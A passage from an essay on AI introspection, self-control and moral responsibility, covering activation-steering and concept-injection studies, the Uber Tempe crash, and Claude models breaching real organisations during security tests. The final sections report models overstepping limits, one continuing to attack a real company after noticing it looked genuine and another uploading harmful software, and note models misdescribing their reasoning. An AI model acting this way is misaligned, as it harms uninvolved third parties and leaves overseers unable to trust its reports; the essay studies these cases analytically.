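- *Reporting.* Give the correct label for a new sentence.
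- *Explicit control.* Write a new sentence that produces activations with a given label.
- *Implicit control.* Shift the activations towards a given label while processing a sentence that the researchers supply.

The models improved at all three tasks as they saw more examples. They did best with the direction that separated moral sentences from immoral ones, fairly well with directions that accounted for much of the variation in their activations, and worse with those that accounted for little. Even at reporting, they did much worse than an ideal observer of the same activations could have done. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the models can monitor and control only a small part of what goes on inside them.

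To measure control, the researchers compared the activations when the model was aiming for label 1 with those when it was aiming for label 0:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average positions along the chosen direction, and *s* is the typical spread around those averages. The effect was much larger for explicit control than for implicit control. Explicit control is indirect, because the model produces a sentence and then reading that sentence brings about the desired activations. The nurse also uses indirect control when she puts on her glasses. Implicit control is closer to direct control. Its effect was near zero in the early layers but larger in deeper layers and larger models.

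The control was also imprecise. For some of the directions that accounted for most variation, examples aimed at a different direction usually shifted the activations more than examples aimed at the right one.

Lindsey doubts that the reporting task requires a model to consult its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 mostly describe decent behaviour, a model can label a new sentence by its content, as any reader could. He also suggests that in the implicit task, the model may be preparing to write a sentence of the requested kind, even though the researchers supply a different one. The shift in activations would then be a by-product of that preparation. He admits that his own copying experiment has a similar weakness, although he instructed the model to write only the sentence.

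The first criticism is strongest for the moral direction, which has an obvious meaning. The models could also partly learn directions with no obvious meaning, but those directions may still have matched some feature of the sentences that a careful reader could notice.

### Internal states that researchers change

A model's internal state can affect its behaviour without being under its control. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for six states they call metacognitive, meaning states that concern the model's own situation or thinking. These were awareness of being evaluated, assessment of its own ability, perceived risk, effort, the expertise of the audience, and whether the task was precise or open-ended.

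For each state, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different frames. One prompt might describe the model as a mathematical expert and the other as a small model that often makes mistakes. The researchers then used a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations which frame it had read. The classifier's average accuracy was 63 per cent for the smallest of five models and almost 100 per cent for two of the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was 74 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, which is also large, so size was not the only factor.

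The researchers next added the classifier's pattern to the activations. Strengthening the pattern for high ability raised one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 25 to 44 per cent. Changing the pattern for effort made a larger model's answers 28 per cent shorter and raised its accuracy from 81 to 88 per cent. The classifier could usually detect the pattern for the audience's expertise, but changing it had almost no effect on most models. A state that researchers can detect may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

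The classifier's results do not justify the word "metacognitive", because two prompts that say different things should produce different activations. Li and colleagues respond that their classifiers also worked on factual questions that were not in the training data. However, those questions came with the same frames, so the classifiers may have detected the frames rather than any self-assessment by the model.

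On either interpretation, the researchers, not the model, changed the states. Their results are evidence that a model's activations affect how well it reasons, but not that the model controls them. If anything, they show how easily someone else can alter a model's performance without changing the question.

### Noticing an inserted concept

A person who notices that someone is interfering with her perception can be more careful. Lindsey tested whether models could notice something similar. He told a model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and injected the pattern for one of 50 words. He counted a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected an injected thought before writing the word, and identified the concept. A model that wrote the word first might have worked out what had happened by reading its own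 output. Another Claude model scored the answers.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the models in public use claimed to detect one. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and found that the injections did not make models more likely to answer yes.

The failures varied with the strength of the injection. A weak injection often had no noticeable effect. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. With a very strong injection, the concept dominated the output. After an injection of "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. This resembles the difference between the nurse's isolated hallucination and florid psychosis.

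The 20 per cent figure also depended on the warning. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Someone who wanted to manipulate a model would presumably not warn it. Even a model that detected an injected concept might be unable to remove it, but Lindsey did not test this.

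When Gurnee and colleagues injected patterns from their lens into Sonnet 4.5 as it read the user's message, the model named the right concept in most trials. They measured which concept the model named rather than whether it noticed the injection unaided, so their higher rate is not an improvement on Lindsey's 20 per cent. Lindsey's figure describes models released in 2025 and may be too low or too high for later ones.

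### Claiming someone else's word

Lindsey's remaining experiment resembles the one in which Wegner and Wheatley made people feel they had intended a movement someone else forced. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically said it was an accident.

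He then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations as the model read the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model now often accepted "bread" as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Neither injecting the pattern for an unrelated word nor injecting "bread" after the inserted answer had the same effect.

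The controls suggest that the model determines whether a word was its own both by rereading the conversation to check whether the word fits and by using a record of what it was about to produce. Lindsey thinks such a mechanism may help models detect users who insert words into the models' answers to get around safeguards.

But the record can be misleading, because after the injection the activations may have contained something like a plan to answer "bread". If so, the model's claim was partly right about its state but wrong about where that state came from. The claim was also wrong about what produced the word, since Lindsey would have inserted "bread" whether or not the plan was there.

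### Whether following an instruction is self-control

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models control themselves. If a prompt asks a model to think about aquariums and its activations come to represent aquariums, the sceptic can say that the input determined the outcome. Lindsey notes that models control their activations in a trivial sense, because their weights determine those activations. He was looking for something more like people's deliberate control of some of their mental processes.

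The fact that someone else made the request does not by itself show that a model lacks control. Van Ee and colleagues also told their viewers which view of the Necker cube to hold, and those who succeeded showed some control even though they were following instructions. But people also use such abilities for their own purposes and sometimes refuse to use them when asked. The copying experiments do not show that a model does either.

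Control theory suggests another difference. A prompt might set a target for a model's activations, as a person sets a thermostat. To apply the test for the controlled variable, a researcher would have to disturb the activations and see whether the model returned them to the target. For example, she could inject a pattern that opposes "aquariums" while the model copies the sentence, then check whether later layers restore the concept.

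Lindsey's copying experiment did not include a disturbance of this kind. Ji-An's implicit task came closer, because the supplied sentence might pull the activations away from the target. If the models controlled their activations tightly, the activations would end up near the target whichever sentence the researchers supplied. The models shifted their activations in the right direction, but much less than when they wrote their own sentences.

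Even good control of this kind would not amount to moral agency, as the thermostat example shows, so it matters whether a model responds to reasons. The experiment with the promised reward suggests that it might, since the model responded to a consequence as well as to a command. However, Lindsey suspects that instructions and incentives work through the same simple mechanism. If so, the promise may have worked only as another instruction.

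A researcher could replace the reward with a moral reason by telling the model that representing aquariums would hurt a third party. One success would not be enough to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, which would require the model to respond intelligibly to a range of reasons, including some that nobody had phrased as a request.

Training gives developers much more influence over a model's internal states than a prompt does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens's readings, and removing the corresponding patterns largely undid the improvement. This training is a little like the upbringing that Aristotle thought people need to enjoy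 the right things. But the model did not choose its training and cannot change its weights during a conversation, while an adult can later try to change what she was brought up to notice.

A model has one clear form of indirect control because it reads what it has written. When Gurnee's team suppressed much of the content their lens detects, Sonnet 4.5 did far worse at mathematics problems it had to answer at once than at the same problems when it could write out its working. Writing let it record what it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations. A model therefore produces many of its own later inputs, even though other people choose the first ones.

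### Whether these reports are introspection

People usually take introspection to be a person's way of knowing her own mind, so applying the word to a language model is contentious. Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet:

- *Accuracy.* The description is true.
- *Grounding.* The description depends on the state, so that it would have been different if the state had been different.
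- *Internality.* The state affects the description from inside the model, and not because the model reads its own earlier output.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state before or while describing it. It does not merely feel an impulse, so to speak, to say the word.

A car's fuel gauge roughly meets the first three conditions, and nobody thinks a car introspects, so the fourth condition is the important one. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for it. He argues that an impulse to say "ocean" would not alone lead a model to answer yes when asked whether it detected an injected thought, so the model must also have registered something about the concept, even if only that it was out of place.

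A simple mechanism may be enough to register that something is out of place. Lindsey's simplest explanation is that the model has a mechanism for detecting anomalies, meaning activations that differ from what the context would normally produce. Detecting injected concepts depended most on a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, while disowning inserted words depended on an earlier layer. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model has several narrow mechanisms instead of a general ability to inspect itself.

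Other researchers define introspection differently. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan require only that a model describe its internal state accurately and that the state help cause the description. Song and colleagues object that a model could meet this standard by reading its own transcripts, which anyone else could also read. They require the model to learn about its state by a process more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation. Lindsey prefers their definition, and his successful trials seem to meet it, since the model identified the concept before any text revealed it.

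A related dispute concerns models that predict their own behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical questions. These models predicted themselves better than other models trained to predict them did, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues answered that a model is better at predicting models more similar to it, and it is most similar to itself. A person may likewise predict her twin's reactions well without access to the twin's mind. Lindsey calls this ability self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to present states.

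Introspection is knowledge of one's own *mental* states, and a deeper objection to the word is that activations are not mental states at all. On that view, the model monitors its own computation, as a laptop monitors its temperature. More experiments like Lindsey's would not settle this, because the two sides can agree on every result and still disagree about what a mental state is.

Some of what models write about themselves probably comes more from their general skill at describing experience than from observing their own states. Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of thoughts and feelings when asked to describe its stream of consciousness. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the content that their lens detects, the descriptions became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when the model described someone waiting by the telephone for bad news. If the richer self-descriptions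 were simply observations of the model's own state, it is hard to see why the model would need the same content to describe an imaginary person.

The invited commentators disagree about how much this matters for consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues call the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced. They add that making information available for reasoning and report is not the same as having experiences, and they remain very uncertain whether models have any. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache expect the supposed gap between the two to disappear once science explains how brains process conscious information. They still see important differences between Claude and people, including that Claude has no body and no lasting memories of its conversations.

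### How people compare

Human introspection is also limited, so failures alone cannot show that a model lacks introspection. Ji-An and colleagues describe earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using several mechanisms together, including one that estimated the sum. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described steps it had not used. On another problem, its description matched its computation.

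Dehaene and Naccache compare this with human mistakes. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose one of two photographs, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other one. Many don't notice the swap, and then explain why they chose the photograph they were handed. Some visual illusions also distort what people report seeing without distorting how they reach for the object. Dehaene and Naccache think people can generally introspect on slow, step-by-step thinking but not on most of the processing that supports it.

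People and models may also have similar limits on what they can keep in mind, although the measurements are hard to compare. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory. Gurnee and colleagues' lens typically detects about 25 active words at once in Sonnet 4.5, but many are related, and Dehaene and Naccache report a later analysis that found only about six coherent ideas. The content the lens detects accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 used the past tense correctly while continuing a story, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Native speakers can likewise use a tense correctly without thinking of its name.

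Differences in practice make it harder to compare how well people and models control their internal states. People and animals have learned to control the activity of a single neuron through neurofeedback, but this training typically takes hours or days and probably changes connections in the brain. The models in Ji-An's study had only the examples in one prompt, and their weights stayed fixed. It would be fairer to give people only a few minutes with the feedback, or to let the models' weights change during training. But if the models were trained, the researchers would decide what they practised, whereas a person who wants to control a phobia can look for training herself.

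## AI systems that acted on a wrong picture of their situation, and who is responsible

Developers can retrain a model to change what it detects and what values it has, and researchers can alter its activations while it runs. Some writers think that this outside control rules out moral agency. If they are right, the question of whether a false picture of the world excuses an AI system does not arise, because the system could never be blamed. The only remaining question is which people are responsible for the harm.

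### Systems that other people can reset

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, base their account of moral agency on the purpose of holding officials responsible. A government office can rely on its staff partly because they have a lasting dislike of losing rank, income or liberty. On this view, a moral agent must respond reliably to penalties and be able to understand and negotiate rules. Penalties deter many social animals, but people cannot discuss rules with a dog, for example. Some AI systems can arguably understand rules, but a designer who makes a system respond to incentives can just as easily make it stop responding. An operator or intruder can also delete the memories on which its aversion to a penalty depends. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only human beings should count as moral agents.

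People's internal states are also partly under other people's control. Parents shape what a child wants, and in Mele's example, brainwashers make Beth devoted to her work in a single night. Suppose a clerk's employer owns a device that could erase the clerk's fear of dismissal. Until the employer uses it, the clerk fears dismissal as much as his colleagues do and weighs the same reasons. As in Fischer and Ravizza's example of the thief, an unused power to control someone does not change how he reached his decision. Engineers' ability to reset an AI system therefore does not by itself show that the system cannot act for moral reasons now.

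The device would still matter to anyone managing the clerk. If his colleagues could not tell whether the employer had used it, they could not count on the threat of dismissal. Schmitz and Bryson mainly address what an institution can rely on, and their argument is strong for that purpose. It gives a government good reason not to let a chatbot take the blame for a decision about someone's benefits. It is weaker as an argument about whether a being can recognise and act on a moral reason.

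Resetting a model and bringing up a child differ mostly in degree, though some of the differences are very large. An upbringing takes years, and an adult can later examine and resist what she was taught. An operator can change a model in moments, change it back, and do the same to thousands of copies.

Human and AI offenders may differ in kind, because it can be unclear which AI to punish. Punishment assumes that whoever suffers it committed the offence, but when a model does something wrong, the offender might be the weights, one running copy, or the product that the company sells under the same name next year. Schmitz and Bryson point out that an AI system need not fear deletion, partly because it may not share an identity with the systems that operators have already deleted. A man with total amnesia raises a similar puzzle, but it is still clear which body to put on trial.

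### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Another reason many philosophers give for denying that AI systems are moral agents is that these systems have no conscious experience. Semler (2025) replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being could have the main capacities for moral agency without any experience. The four she discusses are acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality.

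Her argument about action starts with ordinary beliefs and desires. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher may want a marker pen to write on the board without any feeling of wanting. The leading theories of belief define it by what it represents or how it affects behaviour. If beliefs, desires and intentions can exist without feeling, so can the actions they cause.

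A critic could object that the traveller and the teacher are conscious beings who have some states without feeling, so their cases don't show that a being with no experience at all could have beliefs. Semler's answer depends on theories that define mental states by what they do, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects those theories. Moral concepts such as pain are also a harder case than the concept of a country, because a being that has never felt pain might only know how people use the word.

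Semler does require that an agent's information be available to its memory and reasoning, a condition people sometimes confuse with experience. This matters when a system is wrong about its situation, because it can store a fact that would correct its mistake and still fail to use it. She doesn't claim that any existing AI system has moral concepts. Having them would require at least the ability to tell moral rules from conventions, and probably also the ability to combine concepts freely, so that anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that dogs are scary and cats are cute.

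### Blaming a system that may not deserve it

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that a digital system could be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. As Schmitz and Bryson describe the proposal, such a system can still be "accountable", and people can respond to its misconduct by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson object that this is ordinary computer security, and compare it to swatting a fly. Their objection seems right about the word "accountable", but the proposal marks a useful distinction, close to Bernard Williams's between causing harm and being in a state of mind that makes one answerable for it. Investigators often need to identify which system did the damage before anyone can assign blame.

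Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask what people could achieve by blaming a machine, whether or not it deserves blame. They consider systems that represent how things are, have goals, and act on both. Toddlers and many animals also meet this description, so it does not settle whether blame is deserved. Altehenger and Menges then go through the purposes that blame serves among people:

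- *Retribution.* Blame probably cannot serve this purpose, because it does not hurt a machine. They doubt that it is a good purpose anyway.
- *Changing behaviour.* This could work if engineers built systems that learn from blame.
- *Starting a moral conversation.* People discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders for their own benefit, and could discuss a machine's conduct in the same way.
- *Protest and signalling.* Pedestrians who condemn a self-driving car for putting speed before their safety show that their safety matters, even if the car cannot understand them.
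- *Managing relationships.* Users can stop relying on a system that has let them down.

Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. The most obvious reason against is that blaming the machine may let its designer or the company off too easily. They accept this worry, but reply that sometimes no person will be at fault, and that sometimes a bystander needs to show solidarity with a victim before anyone can find the culprit.

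Most of these purposes do not require a fault in the machine's "will", and people could often achieve them by condemning what happened or whoever built the machine. In another paper, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems can themselves be blameworthy, because some of their states can count as a good or bad quality of will. Even on that view, a false picture of its situation could excuse a system, since a machine that harms someone by mistake may have had no objectionable goal.

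### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation, lists the software's classifications of the woman as the car approached her.

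| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
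| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using its record of where she had been and treated her as an object that had just appeared. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, so none of these predictions had her crossing the road.

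At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because the company was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when it began. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. When the pause ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had designed the software to respond to that situation by sounding an alert and slowing gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

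The software had little excuse for its false picture, if "excuse" applies to a machine, because the error came from how it interpreted good data. The system reported no sensor failure and had detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash. A human driver who could not tell whether a shape was a bicycle or a shopping trolley would still have seen it crossing the road.

The software could also have responded to its own uncertainty. For more than a second it kept switching between two classifications, which would give a careful driver a reason to slow down, but it kept the car at about 45 miles an hour. The one-second pause did allow for a check, like that of the man in Carneades' example who prods a coil of rope before deciding that it isn't a snake. But the car, unlike the man, began its check when it was almost too late to act on the result.

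Uber's engineers had decided what data the software would keep, how it would predict an unknown object's movement and when it could brake, and nobody had fed it false information. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it and could brake as hard as its limits permitted even when it could not avoid a collision.

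### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the software. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. The board found that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the crash.

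The board also listed contributing factors, most of them at Uber. The company had not assessed the risks properly or supervised its operators effectively. It had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that is usually reliable. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It recorded them on video but rarely checked whether they were following its rules. The board also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the victim's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while affected by drugs.

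The NTSB determines probable cause, but it states that it does not assign fault or blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Her plea meant that no jury had to decide how she and the company shared the blame.

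The operator is easier to blame than the umpire Jim Joyce, who may not have known that he was looking the wrong way. She had direct control over where she looked, and watching the road was her job. Schmitz and Bryson cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's warning that the human overseers of an AI system can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a machine they had little control over. This is only partly true of the operator, because she could have steered the car. But her fault does not reduce Uber's. The NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so a company that relies on one person to watch a machine for hours should expect that person's attention to fail sometimes, and Uber had made her the main protection against errors in its software.

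Nothing in the record suggests that the car was a moral agent. Like the thermostat, it responded to the quantities its designers had chosen. The pedestrians whom Altehenger and Menges imagine could protest that the car had put a smooth ride before a woman's life, but the people who had chosen that priority, and who could understand the protest, were at Uber.

### Security tests that reached real companies

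In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It had begun reviewing its past tests after OpenAI reported that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six, involving three models, in which Claude had entered real systems, the earliest in April.

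In each test, the model had to find a piece of data hidden in the network of a fictional company. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the prompt told the models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look. The machines were in fact connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests.

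If Anthropic's account is right, the models mistook real companies for part of an exercise, the reverse of Ajax's mistake in taking cattle for his enemies. If courts applied the rule about mistakes of fact to machines, a model's belief that its target was fictional would count in its favour, because the testers had asked it to break into a fictional target.

One of the three models, an internal research model, broke into a company's application, concluded that the system was real and had nothing to do with the test, and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real internet domain. In four runs it failed to reach the fictional company, found the real one and got into its systems, including a database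 with several hundred rows of live data.

Opus 4.7 is the most difficult of the three to excuse. Anthropic called its case the only one in which a model kept attacking after deciding it was probably in a real environment. Kumari, in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*, reports that in two of the four runs, the model noted that the target looked genuine but reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise. In those runs, the model had recognized that the company was real but was mistaken about whether the testers had permission to include it. Hamit's report does not make clear what the model concluded in the other two.

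The records therefore do not support a single answer to whether the models mistook real targets for part of the exercise. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's own summary that "in most cases" they acted while "holding a false belief about whether the environment was real". That seems a fair description of how all three began, but it fits the later stages of the Opus 4.7 runs badly and leaves open how much Mythos 5 had noticed.

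### Whether the models could have known

The false picture was reasonable at first, because the prompt came from the people running the test and a model has few better sources about its own situation. A human security tester would also believe a list of practice machines that her client gave her.

The evidence changed as the tests went on. A model without internet access cannot reach outside services, but Mythos 5 had to deal with several of them before it could upload its software. Once it reached the first, it had evidence that the prompt was wrong, or at least that somebody had built an unusually thorough imitation. Opus 4.7 found a working company with real-looking data. The human tester would stop at this point and call her client, because a mistake would hurt people who had never agreed to the test. The models could have stopped too, since the research model did.

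The models that continued had some justification, because test designers often make practice targets look real, so realistic detail is weaker evidence in a test than elsewhere. But that is also a reason for caution, because a model that can explain away every sign of reality as part of the exercise cannot discover its mistake, much like a deluded patient who takes all contrary evidence as proof of the plot. How carefully a model should check depends on what it might damage, and here it might have harmed strangers. Anthropic seems to partly agree. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, quotes its judgment that the models' actions "fall short of ideal behavior".

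Claims about what the models "believed" are inferences from the reasoning they wrote down. Models can misdescribe their own reasoning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its arithmetic, so even though Opus 4.7 wrote that a company must be part of the exercise, that may not be why it continued.

Even if the written reasoning is accurate, it cannot show that a model responded to a moral reason. The research model stopped after concluding that the system was both real and unconnected to the exercise. This gave it a moral reason to stop, because real people owned the system, and a practical one, because a system outside the exercise would not contain the data it was looking for. Opus 4.7 thought that its target was still part of the exercise, so it lacked the practical reason, and it carried on. To separate the two reasons, a researcher would need to put a model in a safe imitation where the hidden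 data seemed to be on a stranger's computer, and see whether the model left it alone.

### Dividing the responsibility

Anthropic has a great deal at stake in how the incidents are explained. It described them as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to pursue the goals their developers intend. A badly configured network is easier to fix than a model with the wrong priorities, and less alarming to customers. The company also said it had found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This may well be true, but outsiders would need the full transcripts to check it. The NTSB is better placed to give an impartial account because it is an independent agency, though it also relied on the company involved, Uber, for the car's data.

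Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular set out to deceive the models, and according to Anthropic neither firm knew about the connection until July. In this respect the false prompt resembles the misprinted label on the nurse's vial. But the printer of a label can foresee that someone will rely on it, and the firms knew they were asking capable models to break into computers. Whoever was responsible for isolating the machines should have tested the isolation. Anthropic also wrote a prompt with no limits on where to search, and months passed before anyone noticed the first break-in. How much fault each firm bears depends on what each had told the other about the network, since a "misunderstanding" could be mostly one side's doing.

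Opus 4.7's decision to continue does not reduce this responsibility. If the model is not a moral agent, its conduct is another defect that its developer must correct. If it is a moral agent, it shares the blame with the people who misled it, just as a nurse who ignores an odd colour in a vial shares the blame with whoever carelessly printed the label.

The three organisations had not agreed to any of this, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. All three have a claim to have the damage repaired, even if nobody was seriously at fault. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", so it accepted the work of making amends without saying who was to blame.
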